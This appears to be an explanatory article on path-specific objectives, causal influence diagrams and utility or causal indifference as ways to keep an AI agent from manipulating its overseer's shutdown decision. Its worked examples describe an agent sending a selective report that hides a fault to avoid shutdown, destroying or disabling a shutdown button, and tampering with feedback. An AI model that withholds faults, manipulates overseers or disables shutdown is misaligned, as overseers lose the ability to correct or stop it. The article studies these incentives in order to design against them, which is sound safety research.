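# Path-specific objectives: letting an AI agent inform its overseers without a motive to manipulate them

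## The shutdown decision, causal diagrams and incentives

A path-specific objective is a training objective that rewards an AI agent only for the effects of its actions that occur through chosen causal paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed such objectives in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for settings that contain "delicate state", meaning a part of the world, such as a person's beliefs or decisions, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One example is the decision by an overseer (a person or group) to let an agent continue its work or shut it down. This case is awkward because the agent is often the overseer's best source of information.

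Most agents score higher by running than by stopping, since a stopped agent completes no tasks. Any message that makes shutdown less likely therefore raises the agent's expected score, whether the message is true, misleading or irrelevant. But the overseer needs the agent's messages. An agent that has spent a night rewriting a database has information about it that the overseer could recover only with hours of work, and a ban on communication would remove that information along with the pressure on the overseer. A designer would like the agent to inform the overseer without having a motive to sway the overseer. The main open question about the approach is whether this is possible when the agent can do both in the same sentences.

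### Corrigibility and the ban on manipulation

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the problem in the form from which much later work starts. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four things this must include:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
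- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

The ban on manipulation and deception is the rule that most directly governs what an agent says. But an agent also has a duty to report broken safety measures, and it would breach that duty if it stayed quiet to avoid the risk of manipulating or deceiving anyone.

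Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for deception is generally an unsatisfactory remedy. If the agent still gains when its programmers hold a false belief, the penalty only gives it a reason to look for ways of producing that belief that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. For example, a report could contain only true statements but leave out facts that would change the overseer's decision, so a penalty on false statements wouldn't apply. Carey's (2024) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, lists withholding information alongside threats and deception as the primary manipulation concern when a powerful agent faces shutdown.

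The argument against penalties is about capable agents. Soares and colleagues grant that it is straightforward to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. Problems start when the agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or psychologically manipulating the programmers. A penalty might be good enough for a weak agent, but for a strong one they want a design in which the motive to do such things never arises. Checking a design for this requires a definition of the motive that does not depend on guessing what goes on inside the agent.

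### Graphs, functions and interventions

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has decision nodes, where the agent chooses; utility nodes, whose sum the agent maximises; and chance nodes for everything else that matters (later papers call these structure nodes). An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, but the system sees only a step count, so the arrow into the decision starts at the step count.

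The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving each chance and utility node a structural function, which determines the node's value from the values of its parents and a random input of its own. All the randomness in the model comes from these inputs. The decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which then serves as its function. Once the policy and the random inputs are fixed, so is the value of every node.

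The functions let us work out what happens when someone sets a variable by hand. This intervention, written do(X = x), replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Setting a variable is different from observing it. In an example of Carey's, a sprinkler that waters a lawn has a 50% chance of being on. Someone who sees healthy grass should raise that estimate to 90%, but someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler and should stay at 50%.

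*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the remaining concepts with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online (L). This affects attendance (A), and both affect test performance (T). The potential responses $A_l$ and $T_l$ are the attendance and the test result that would follow if the lecturer put the lecture online. In an example with invented numbers, a student who comes to an offline lecture scores 70, the recording adds 5 marks, and staying at home takes away 20. If this student stays at home when the lecture is online, then T is 70 without the recording, and $T_l$ is 70 + 5 − 20 = 55.

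Suppose the lecturer wants to know how much of that loss comes through attendance. The lecturer would compute $T_{A_l}$, the test result if the lecture stayed offline but the student attended as though it were online. In that case the student stays at home without a recording and scores 50. This is a nested counterfactual, because the outcome of one hypothetical (attendance, had the lecture been online) becomes the intervention in another. Going online lowers the score by 15 marks overall, with 20 lost through attendance and 5 gained through the recording. The lecturer's choice never produces the combination of an offline lecture and online attendance in reality, but computing it in the model isolates the decision's effect through one variable.

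### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose the lecturer now chooses whether to put the lecture online and wants high marks. With the numbers above, the best choice is to keep it offline, which earns 70. If attendance alone behaved as though the lecture were online, the lecturer would get 50. The lecturer's influence on attendance therefore affects the lecturer's utility, and in that sense the lecturer has a motive to control attendance.

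Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. In a model with one decision D, the agent has such an incentive over a variable X, given the information $pa_D$ available at the decision, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_D\,]$$

for some alternative decision d. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left-hand side is what it would expect if it acted in the same way but X took the value it would have had under d. Carey and colleagues had used the shorter name "control incentive" a year earlier, and it is their version that spells out the words "some alternative decision".

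The condition uses "not equal" rather than "greater than" so that it also covers cases like the following. If the recording is worth 25 marks instead of 5, going online becomes optimal, at 75 against 70. If attendance were still what it would be for an offline lecture, going online would yield 95. The lecturer cannot have that combination, but attendance still affects the outcome and the lecturer's choice still affects attendance, so the incentive is present here too.

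The functions are often unknown, but the concept is still usable because its test needs only the graph. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is such a path, we can choose functions that create the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent's only optimal choice is then 1, which earns 1. If X had instead taken the value it has under the choice 0, the agent would have earned 0.

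An instrumental control incentive requires both parts of the path, from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the agent's utility. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had earlier worked with a broader notion, the intervention incentive, which an agent has whenever it could gain from being handed control over a variable. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program always has an intervention incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, although it has no means of bringing one about. In the fuller lecture diagram, illness among the students lowers attendance, so a lecturer who could cure it would do so. But putting a lecture online doesn't affect illness, so there is no path from the decision to illness and no instrumental control incentive over it.

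The same test gives a more worrying result for a recommender system. In Everitt and Carey's diagram, the system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The user's opinions after seeing the posts are therefore on a path from decision to utility, though the original opinions are not. This means the system may gain by changing what the user thinks, for instance because an emotional user clicks more predictably.

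### A report on a fault

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent has found a fault in its own work, and the overseer asks for a report before deciding whether to shut the agent down. The agent earns 10 if the overseer lets it continue and 0 if the overseer shuts it down. It can send a full report, a selective report covering only what went well, a plea for sympathy that omits the fault, or nothing.

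| Message | Chance that the overseer lets the agent continue | Agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.1 | 1 |
| Selective report | 0.8 | 8 |
| Plea for sympathy | 0.6 | 6 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 5 |

In the diagram, the fault is a chance node with an arrow to the agent's decision, the message, because the agent has seen the fault when it writes. Further arrows run from the message to the overseer's beliefs, from those beliefs to the overseer's decision, and from that decision to the agent's reward. The overseer's decision is a chance node, even though a person makes it, because the diagram describes the agent's decision problem. Carey's general diagram of a shutdown problem also includes, after the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey and a node for whether the agent has in fact shut down. Its utility node represents the human's welfare rather than the agent's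 reward. In the example, the agent always obeys, which keeps the focus on the message.

The path from message to reward passes through the overseer's beliefs and decision, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over both. In this example, the agent does have that incentive over the decision. Its optimal message is the selective report, which gives it an expected reward of 8. If the overseer instead made the decision that would follow a full report, with everything else unchanged, the agent's expected reward would be 1. The agent has no such incentive over the fault, because its message cannot undo the fault.

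Computing counterfactuals for a single case requires a structural function for the overseer's decision. One function that fits the table uses a number drawn from 1 to 10, each equally likely, to represent the overseer's mood, workload and other unmodelled circumstances. The overseer lets the agent continue after a full report if the number is 1, after a selective report if it is 8 or less, after the plea if it is 6 or less, and after silence if it is 5 or less. With a draw of 7, then, the agent continues only if it sends the selective report. Other functions also fit the table. If the overseer instead continues after a full report only on a draw of 10, the four probabilities are unchanged, but an overseer who draws 10 would now let the agent continue after a full report and shut it down after a selective one. No experiment that sends one message to each overseer can distinguish the two models.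 The incentive is the same in both, because it depends here only on averages.

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that acts, learns whether the programmers have pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. They prove that if the payoff after shutdown is low enough, the agent prefers a first action that makes the button press less likely, even if that action otherwise lowers its payoff. Suppose a selective report takes effort and reduces the reward for continuing from 10 to 10 − c. The agent still prefers it to the full report if 0.8 × (10 − c) is more than 1, which is true for any c below 8.75. To keep the overseer from learning about the fault, the agent would therefore give up most of the reward for continuing.

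Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not solve the problem either if the reward is too large. If the reward is 12 instead of 0, the full report has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, compared with 10.4 for the selective one. The agent now reports its fault in full, which looks honest, but it would do even better by exaggerating the fault if that made shutdown more certain. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the shutdown button.

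Their ban is on *attempts* to manipulate, which raises the question of whether an incentive counts as an attempt. Carey relates the incentive to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, under which an agent intends its effect on a variable if a worse policy would have done as well as the chosen one had that effect been guaranteed. If the overseer were guaranteed to decide as they would after a selective report, the full report would also earn 8. The selective report was better only because of its effect on the overseer, so on this definition the agent intends that effect. This kind of intent has the same graphical test as the incentive, but it concerns the world as the agent believes it to be, while the incentive concerns the world as modelled.

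### What a diagram can rule out

A missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive, but the presence of a path shows only that one is possible. If the overseer in the example ignored all messages and continued with probability 0.5, every message would earn 5 and there would be no incentive. Someone who drew the diagram without knowing this would still include the arrow. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often the incentive exists when the diagram allows it. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the 8.75 above came from the table.

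The test also covers only influence that serves as a means to utility. An agent may change the overseer's beliefs as a by-product of doing something else well, and Carey uses a separate concept, the impact incentive, for that case.

The more serious weakness is that someone has to draw the diagram correctly. Everitt and Carey answer that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the agent's objective themselves. That is fair for the arrow from the overseer's decision to the reward, but less so for whatever happens between a message and a person's beliefs. Even a correct diagram depends on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the designer draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the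 future state of its environment lies on a path to utility. If the designer draws only the component that picks the highest estimate, the path runs straight from the choice to the estimate, bypassing the future state, and the agent has no incentive to influence that state. The machine and any harm it does to its surroundings are the same in both diagrams. A designer who claims to have removed a path therefore has to show a change in how the agent earns its score, not just in how the diagram is drawn.

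The agent has an incentive to influence the overseer's decision only if its message affects that decision and the decision affects its reward. The overseer asked for the message in order to act on it, so the message has to keep its effect. The designer can still change how the decision affects the reward, as path-specific objectives and a related design called causal indifference do.

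## Removing the agent's reward for influencing the decision

The simplest way to change how the decision affects the reward is to give the agent the same reward for stopping as it would have received for continuing. This is the idea behind utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivates it with the example of a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The detonator gives little protection by itself, because a very capable system would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. A system indifferent to whether the explosives went off would have no reason to do so.

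In the fault-report example, the agent gets a reward of 10 if the overseer lets it continue. A reward of 0 for shutdown gave it a motive to prevent shutdown, and a reward of 12 gave it a motive to cause shutdown. If the reward for shutdown is also 10, the agent gets 10 whichever of the four messages it sends, so it has neither motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, requires only that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

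### A compensating payment

A fixed payment works here because every message leaves the reward for continuing at 10. Usually an agent's earlier actions change what it can earn later, so the payment has to change with them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write H = 1 if the overseer lets the agent continue and H = 0 if the overseer requests shutdown. The agent has a normal reward $R^N$ for its task and a shutdown reward $R^S$ for stopping properly. After a shutdown request it receives $R^S$ plus a compensating payment

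$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0],$$

where both expectations depend on what the agent did before the request. Its expected total is then

$$P(H{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1].$$

The chance of a shutdown request has dropped out, so before the overseer decides, the agent acts as if no request could come.

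Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use a corrective reward of this kind to switch an agent from one reward function to another. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to customers it judges to be adults, and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. Staff check the age of one customer in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everyone a wristband, because this earns an average of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by how old each customer looks. With the correction, the robot receives an extra reward at the changeover, equal to what it could still have earned under the first reward function minus what it expects to earn under the second. This cancels the gain from extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to customers who look old enough, and then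 serves anyone wearing one.

The same cancellation leaves the agent unprepared for shutdown. Suppose the agent that is rewriting a database can first write a script that restores the data if someone stops it halfway. Writing the script takes time, which lowers $R^N$ from 10 to 9. A shutdown without the script corrupts the database, so $R^S$ is −5. The script raises $R^S$ to 0. If the agent skips the script, the compensating reward is 10 − (−5) = 15, which brings its total after a shutdown to 10. If it writes the script, the compensating reward is 9 and so is the total. The agent therefore skips the script even when a shutdown is almost certain, because the compensating reward makes up for any damage from the shutdown. As Carey and Everitt note, a utility-indifferent agent also has no incentive to maintain equipment that only a shutdown would use, or to avoid building other agents that ignore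 shutdown requests.

The expression $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$ has a further problem, which is that it averages only over cases in which the overseer lets the agent continue. Suppose a job is equally likely to go well, earning 10, or badly, earning 2. If the overseer's decision doesn't depend on how the job is going, the average is 6. But if the agent gets the overseer to stop it whenever the job goes badly, the average excludes the bad cases and rises to 10. The agent therefore has a motive to influence which jobs the overseer stops. To remove this motive, the designer has to set the decision by intervention instead of conditioning on it.

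Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also rewards an agent as though no shutdown would follow, but lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty. With every action, the agent chooses whether to accept or refuse changes to its goal, and shutdown counts as such a change. Its reward is the value the action would have under its original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. If the designer bans refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button. Under Hudson's reward, it goes straight to its target and accepts any request, because the detour takes time and would only prevent requests that it could refuse anyway.

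That argument rules out interference only when interfering would lower the agent's reward, and Hudson recommends making any disruption of the update channel lower that reward at least slightly. This is harder to arrange for speech, because a selective report lowers the reward no more than a full one does, so the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Hudson relies on the original goal to give the agent reason to keep the human informed and to ensure that a shutdown does no harm.

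### Ignoring effects through one channel

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a more general idea that she credits to Chris Olah. Let A be the agent's action, B the channel whose influence the agent should ignore, and C the outcome that it cares about. For two probability distributions over actions, d and d′, she defines

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(C)\,], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

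In this formula, the first action, A, determines the channel, and the second, A′, determines everything else about the outcome. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d, given the channel that d produces. The agent therefore cannot gain from an action's effect on B, but it can gain from the action's other effects.

Taylor illustrates this with a game in which B is whether someone presses a shutdown button. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and rewards shutting down if somebody does.

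| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if we hold it unpressed | Utility if we hold it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | Stays unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Humans press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Stays unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets a utility of 9. Under Taylor's rule this is never optimal, because with the button held unpressed the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. But no other single action is optimal either. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, humans press the button, and with the button held pressed it should have shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half, which scores 5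 by Taylor's measure. The actual utility is 0 in both cases, since the agent either shuts down without a request or makes paperclips that no longer count. The rule removes the motive to destroy the button, but the resulting agent plans for a button state unrelated to its own choice.

A comment under the post describes another drawback. An agent sees a coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 1 if it is not. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would earn 1.5 on average, but an agent that follows Taylor's rule always makes paperclips and averages 1. Its objective draws the button's state independently of the coin it saw, so the coin carries no information about the button. For the same reason, an agent that saw its overseer preparing to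 shut it down would not take this as a cue to tidy up.

### Causal indifference

Causal indifference avoids the need for a mixture of actions by scoring a policy under both possible instructions. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The first term measures how well the policy does its task with the instruction set to "continue", and the second measures how well it stops with the instruction set to "shut down". Neither term includes the agent's influence on H, so the four reports in the example all score 10 + 0 = 10. In Taylor's game, an action's score is the sum of its two utilities in the table. Immediate shutdown and making 10 paperclips both score 10, while destroying the button scores 9, so the agent doesn't need to randomize between actions.

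An agent with this objective also prepares for shutdown. It scores 9 + 0 = 9 if it writes the script that protects the database, and 10 − 5 = 5 if it doesn't. It has no reason to steer the overseer towards stopping the bad jobs, because the first term averages over good and bad jobs. Carey and Everitt prove that, with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the optimal agent always obeys a shutdown instruction, provided that obedience is possible. To prove the wider guarantee that the agent benefits the human, they must also assume that an indifferent agent leaves the overseer able to recognise when a shutdown is needed, but the objective doesn't reward the agent for doing so.

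Taylor examined this type of objective in a second post from 2016, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She imagines a hidden mechanism that very rarely blocks the button and equally rarely presses it. The agent earns reward only in those rare cases, when a person's effort to press the button makes no difference. One result is that the agent accepts bad bets, because it acts as if the state of the button were unrelated to whether anyone had tried to press it.

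The more serious problem arises when people try to press the button, find that nothing happens, and use other means to stop the agent. Taylor points out that the agent would have a motive to prevent this, for instance by psychological manipulation. In the example of the fault, suppose an overseer who wanted a shutdown but did not get one revokes the agent's access to the database, cutting its reward for continuing from 10 to 4. With H set to 1, a full report then scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and a selective report scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The designer has cut the path through the instruction, but to protect the overseer, the design must also cut the path from the message through the overseer's beliefs to the revoked access.

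### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues therefore begin by dividing the state of the environment into two parts. The delicate part, Z, contains what the agent should not use as a means to its ends. The robust part, S, contains everything the agent may freely influence to gain reward. For the database agent, the speed and accuracy of the database would be robust, while the overseer's beliefs and decision would be delicate.

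Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state can be hard to write a reward for:

- It may have no well-defined ethical ranking, or a ranking may be unethical to write down. A person's political views are an example.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If the state is the physical device that computes the reward, an agent that alters the device may also remove the penalty for altering it.
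- The law may forbid the reward. If the state is the market price of an asset, deliberately influencing it may be market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate. A second agent may rely on a measure of the first agent's performance, for example, or a judge may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

The second and the last reasons apply most clearly to an overseer's decision. To reward the agent for the *right* decision, the designers would need to know in advance when the agent should be shut down. They have an overseer because they do not know this. They have also given the decision to the overseer, not the agent.

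Leaving Z out of the reward function is not enough. An agent rewarded only for a fast database still gains from the overseer's decision to let it continue, because it can't speed up the database after being shut down. In the formal model, the agent's action and both parts of the current state influence both parts of the next state at each time step, and the reward can depend on all of them. The action can therefore affect the reward through Z even if the designer leaves Z out of the reward function.

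### Path-specific effects

The tool for separating these routes comes from work by Judea Pearl in 2001. To compute the effect of an action along chosen paths, we first pick a default action for comparison and decide which arrows in the diagram should carry the effect. We then compute the outcome in a modified model. A variable at the end of a kept arrow receives the value that results from the new action, while a variable at the end of a cut arrow receives the value that it would have received under the default. In symbols, the structural function $f_i$ of each variable becomes

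$$\bar f_i(pa_i, \epsilon; G') = f_i\big(pa_i(G'),\; \overline{pa}_i(\tilde G'),\; \epsilon\big).$$

Here G′ is the set of kept arrows and G̃′ is the set of cut ones. The first argument is the variable's inputs along kept arrows, the second is the default values of its inputs along cut arrows, and ε is the random inputs, which are the same in both cases. The path-specific effect is the difference the new action makes to the outcome in this modified model.

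In the lecture example, suppose we want to measure the effect of going online that does not pass through attendance. We take "offline" as the default and cut the arrow from the lecturer's decision to attendance. The student then has the recording but still attends, as they would for an offline lecture, and scores 75 instead of 70. The path-specific effect is the 5 marks that the recording adds.

### The path-specific objective

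A path-specific objective uses such an effect as the agent's score. For an action a at time t, Farquhar and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \epsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}},$$

where $SE_{G'}$ is the path-specific effect along the kept arrows, $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total reward, $\bar a$ is the default action and π is the policy that the agent currently expects to follow in later steps. Filling in the later steps with π turns a long sequence of decisions into a single one, which is what the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive requires.

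From time t onwards, Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow to the delicate state from an action or from the robust state. They cut the arrows from the robust state because an agent could otherwise influence the overseer indirectly. For instance, a database agent might leave the overseer's inbox alone but edit a log file that the overseer reads. They keep the arrows from the delicate state to the robust state and to the reward.

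Their Proposition 1 states that the resulting diagram admits no instrumental control incentive over Z, and that the objective equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon),$$

apart from a constant. This is the total reward if the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as it would have under the default action.

The first claim holds because an instrumental control incentive over Z requires a directed path from the action through Z to the reward. Any path from the action to Z must enter Z either directly from an action or from the robust state. The designer has removed both kinds of arrow, so no such path exists.

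The second claim follows from how the cuts change the structural functions. No effect of a can reach the delicate state Z, so Z keeps the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that it would have had under the default action, and every other variable depends on those values and on a. The path-specific effect is the total reward in this modified model minus the reward under the default action. The subtracted term is the same for every a, so we can drop it without changing which action is best.

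The path-specific objective changes how the agent is scored, but the real environment still contains the arrows that the designer cut. An agent that is optimal for this objective is also optimal for ordinary reward in the modified model, so the modified diagram determines its incentives. This conclusion applies only to an agent that does optimise the objective, and the proof does not show that a given training process will produce one. The conclusion also requires that the values filled in for Z not depend on anything the action influences, because such a dependence would restore the path. How to choose the default and estimate those values is a separate problem.

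### Scoring the report on the fault

In the running example, the delicate state consists of the overseer's beliefs and decision, so the designer cuts the arrow from the message to the beliefs. The default is silence, after which the overseer lets the agent continue with probability 0.5. The score uses this probability whatever message the agent sends.

| Message | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
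|---|---|---|
| Full report | 1 | 5 |
| Selective report | 8 | 5 |
| Plea for sympathy | 6 | 5 |
| Silence | 5 | 5 |

We can check this with the overseer's random draw from 1 to 10. On a draw of 7, the overseer would shut the agent down after silence but let it continue after a selective report. The selective report scores 0, even though the agent continues. On a draw of 3, the overseer would let the agent continue after silence but shut it down after a full report. The full report scores 10, even though the agent stops. The overseer's real decision still takes effect, and only the score excludes the message's influence on it.

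The agent now prefers silence to manipulation whenever manipulation takes effort that lowers its reward. If the effort of writing a selective report lowers the reward for continuing by 1, from 10 to 9, the report scores 4.5, while silence scores 5. Under the ordinary objective, the agent would have preferred the selective report as long as the effort lowered that reward by less than 3.75, since 0.8 × (10 − 3.75) = 5. But a full report that takes the same effort also scores 4.5, so the agent has lost its reason to inform the overseer as well, and a designer who wants full reports has to supply that reason separately.

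### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small simulated environment, in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way always works but earns a reward of only 1, because the ice-cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can change it by pushing them into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short way.

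The path-specific agent receives its score as if the person stayed where they were at the time of the decision. To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a corrected return, which includes a penalty of 11 for barging that the agents never received in training.

| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
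| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent does not barge, because barging does not open the short way when the person's position is held fixed. Its ordinary return is much lower than the standard agent's, as Farquhar and colleagues intend, because that return leaves out the person's welfare. They acknowledge that a simple penalty would have worked equally well here. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in a world with three actions and a two-valued delicate state, but does not test whether anyone could draw the same boundary around a person's beliefs.

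### Responding to changes without aiming at them

In the last row of the table, one action in ten is random, so the agent sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short way on purpose. This is consistent with the objective, because the agent recalculates from the current state at each step. With the person already in the river, the short way earns 10 whatever the agent does to the person's position from then on. The cuts remove the arrows into the delicate state but leave the arrows out of it, so the agent can still observe Z and adapt to it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, and they note that an agent that never took the short way would have a lower corrected return. The accidents do raise the agent's ordinary return, though, so a developer who compared the two path-specific agents by that measure would pick the one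 that sometimes acts at random.

To obey, an agent must also respond to the delicate state. If the overseer requests shutdown but the designer still scores the agent as if the overseer had let it continue, the agent has no reason to stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that basing the reward on what would have happened under a default policy is therefore unsuitable if people want to control the agent through the actual event. Recalculating from the overseer's actual decision, once it is made, avoids this problem. Causal indifference also avoids it, because its second term rewards the agent for stopping when told to stop.

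Having no motive to influence a variable is different from trying to keep it unchanged or trying not to influence it. Suppose a monitoring tool warns the overseer about the fault, and the overseer begins to consider a shutdown. An agent that tried to keep the overseer's decision unchanged would have a reason to send a reassuring message. A path-specific agent would not, because the message's effect on the decision doesn't count toward its reward. In the fault example, an agent that tried not to influence the decision would stay silent, since even an honest full report lowers the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.1. The path-specific objective allows that report without rewarding its effect on the decision. It also allows unwanted side effects, so its safety depends on how well the delicate state withstands influence that is not aimed at it.

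### Earlier methods as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this framework. The proposals differ in what they protect and in what they substitute for it when calculating the score.

| Method | Delicate state | Value used in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the reward | Feedback on a separate action drawn from the same policy |
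| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model of those preferences, learned once and then kept fixed |
| Counterfactual reward | The agent's reward function | The reward function that would have resulted from a different policy |
| Causal indifference | The shutdown instruction | "Continue" and "shut down", each set from outside |

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, addresses agents that tamper with their own feedback. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, so it can't raise its score by taking an action that corrupts the feedback on that same action. A frozen preference model serves a similar purpose for recommender systems. The system earns reward for satisfying the preferences the user had when the designers froze the model, so it gains nothing by changing the user's preferences.

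The wristband robot shows how a counterfactual reward works. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward it for serving a customer who *would* have a wristband if the robot had always checked ages, and penalise it for serving anyone else. Handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the robot's reward, because its choice at the door does not affect who would have passed an age check. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes to be adults. In 2023, Carey and Everitt added causal indifference to this family of methods, since its objective cuts the path from the agent's first decision to the instruction. Taylor's rule also belongs to the family, although it has no separate robust state and mostly concerns single decisions.

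A designer can also cut the paths that run through later time steps. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it. By the same graphical test, an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have one over all of them. The overseer's approval still lies on a path from the action to the reward, so the agent can have an incentive to influence that approval.

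## Choosing and estimating the comparison case

The path-specific scores of 5 in the fault example all depend on the 0.5 chance that the overseer would let a silent agent continue, which the designer has to estimate. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, the designer first chooses a default action for the current step and a policy for later steps, and then chooses a way to estimate how the delicate state would have developed under them. This estimate is written $\bar z$.

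The estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation or on anything the action affects. Suppose the designer lets the overseer read the report and then asks what they would have decided without it. The report has already influenced the overseer by the time they answer. The agent therefore has a motive to write a report that makes the overseer feel they would have been generous anyway, because such a report raises its score.

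Farquhar and colleagues also want an estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. Otherwise the objective shifts as the agent learns, and the standard proofs that training converges don't apply. Decoupled approval doesn't meet this condition, because it draws its comparison action from the current policy.

### Three baselines

The most principled option, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is a policy baseline. The designer picks a trustworthy default policy $\bar\pi$ and works out where the delicate state would be n steps later if the agent followed it. If the state is now (s, z), the chance that it is (s′, z′) one step later is

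$$\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid s,z)\;p(s',z'\mid s,z,a),$$

where p describes how the environment responds to an action. The sum averages over the actions that the default policy might choose. The designer repeats this step n times and then adds up the cases that end in the same delicate state. This requires a model of the whole system, so Farquhar and colleagues offer two simpler substitutes.

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs | A version for the shutdown decision |
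|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | A trusted default policy and a good simulation of the full system | The decision if the agent stays silent |
| State | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | A rule for how the delicate state usually develops | The usual decision after a neutral report by another system |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the state, and reason to expect little change | A provisional decision recorded before the agent speaks |

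Silence is easy to specify but not always neutral. An overseer who expects a report may take its absence as a bad sign and, if the silence continues, may send someone to inspect the database. A policy baseline has to include these reactions.

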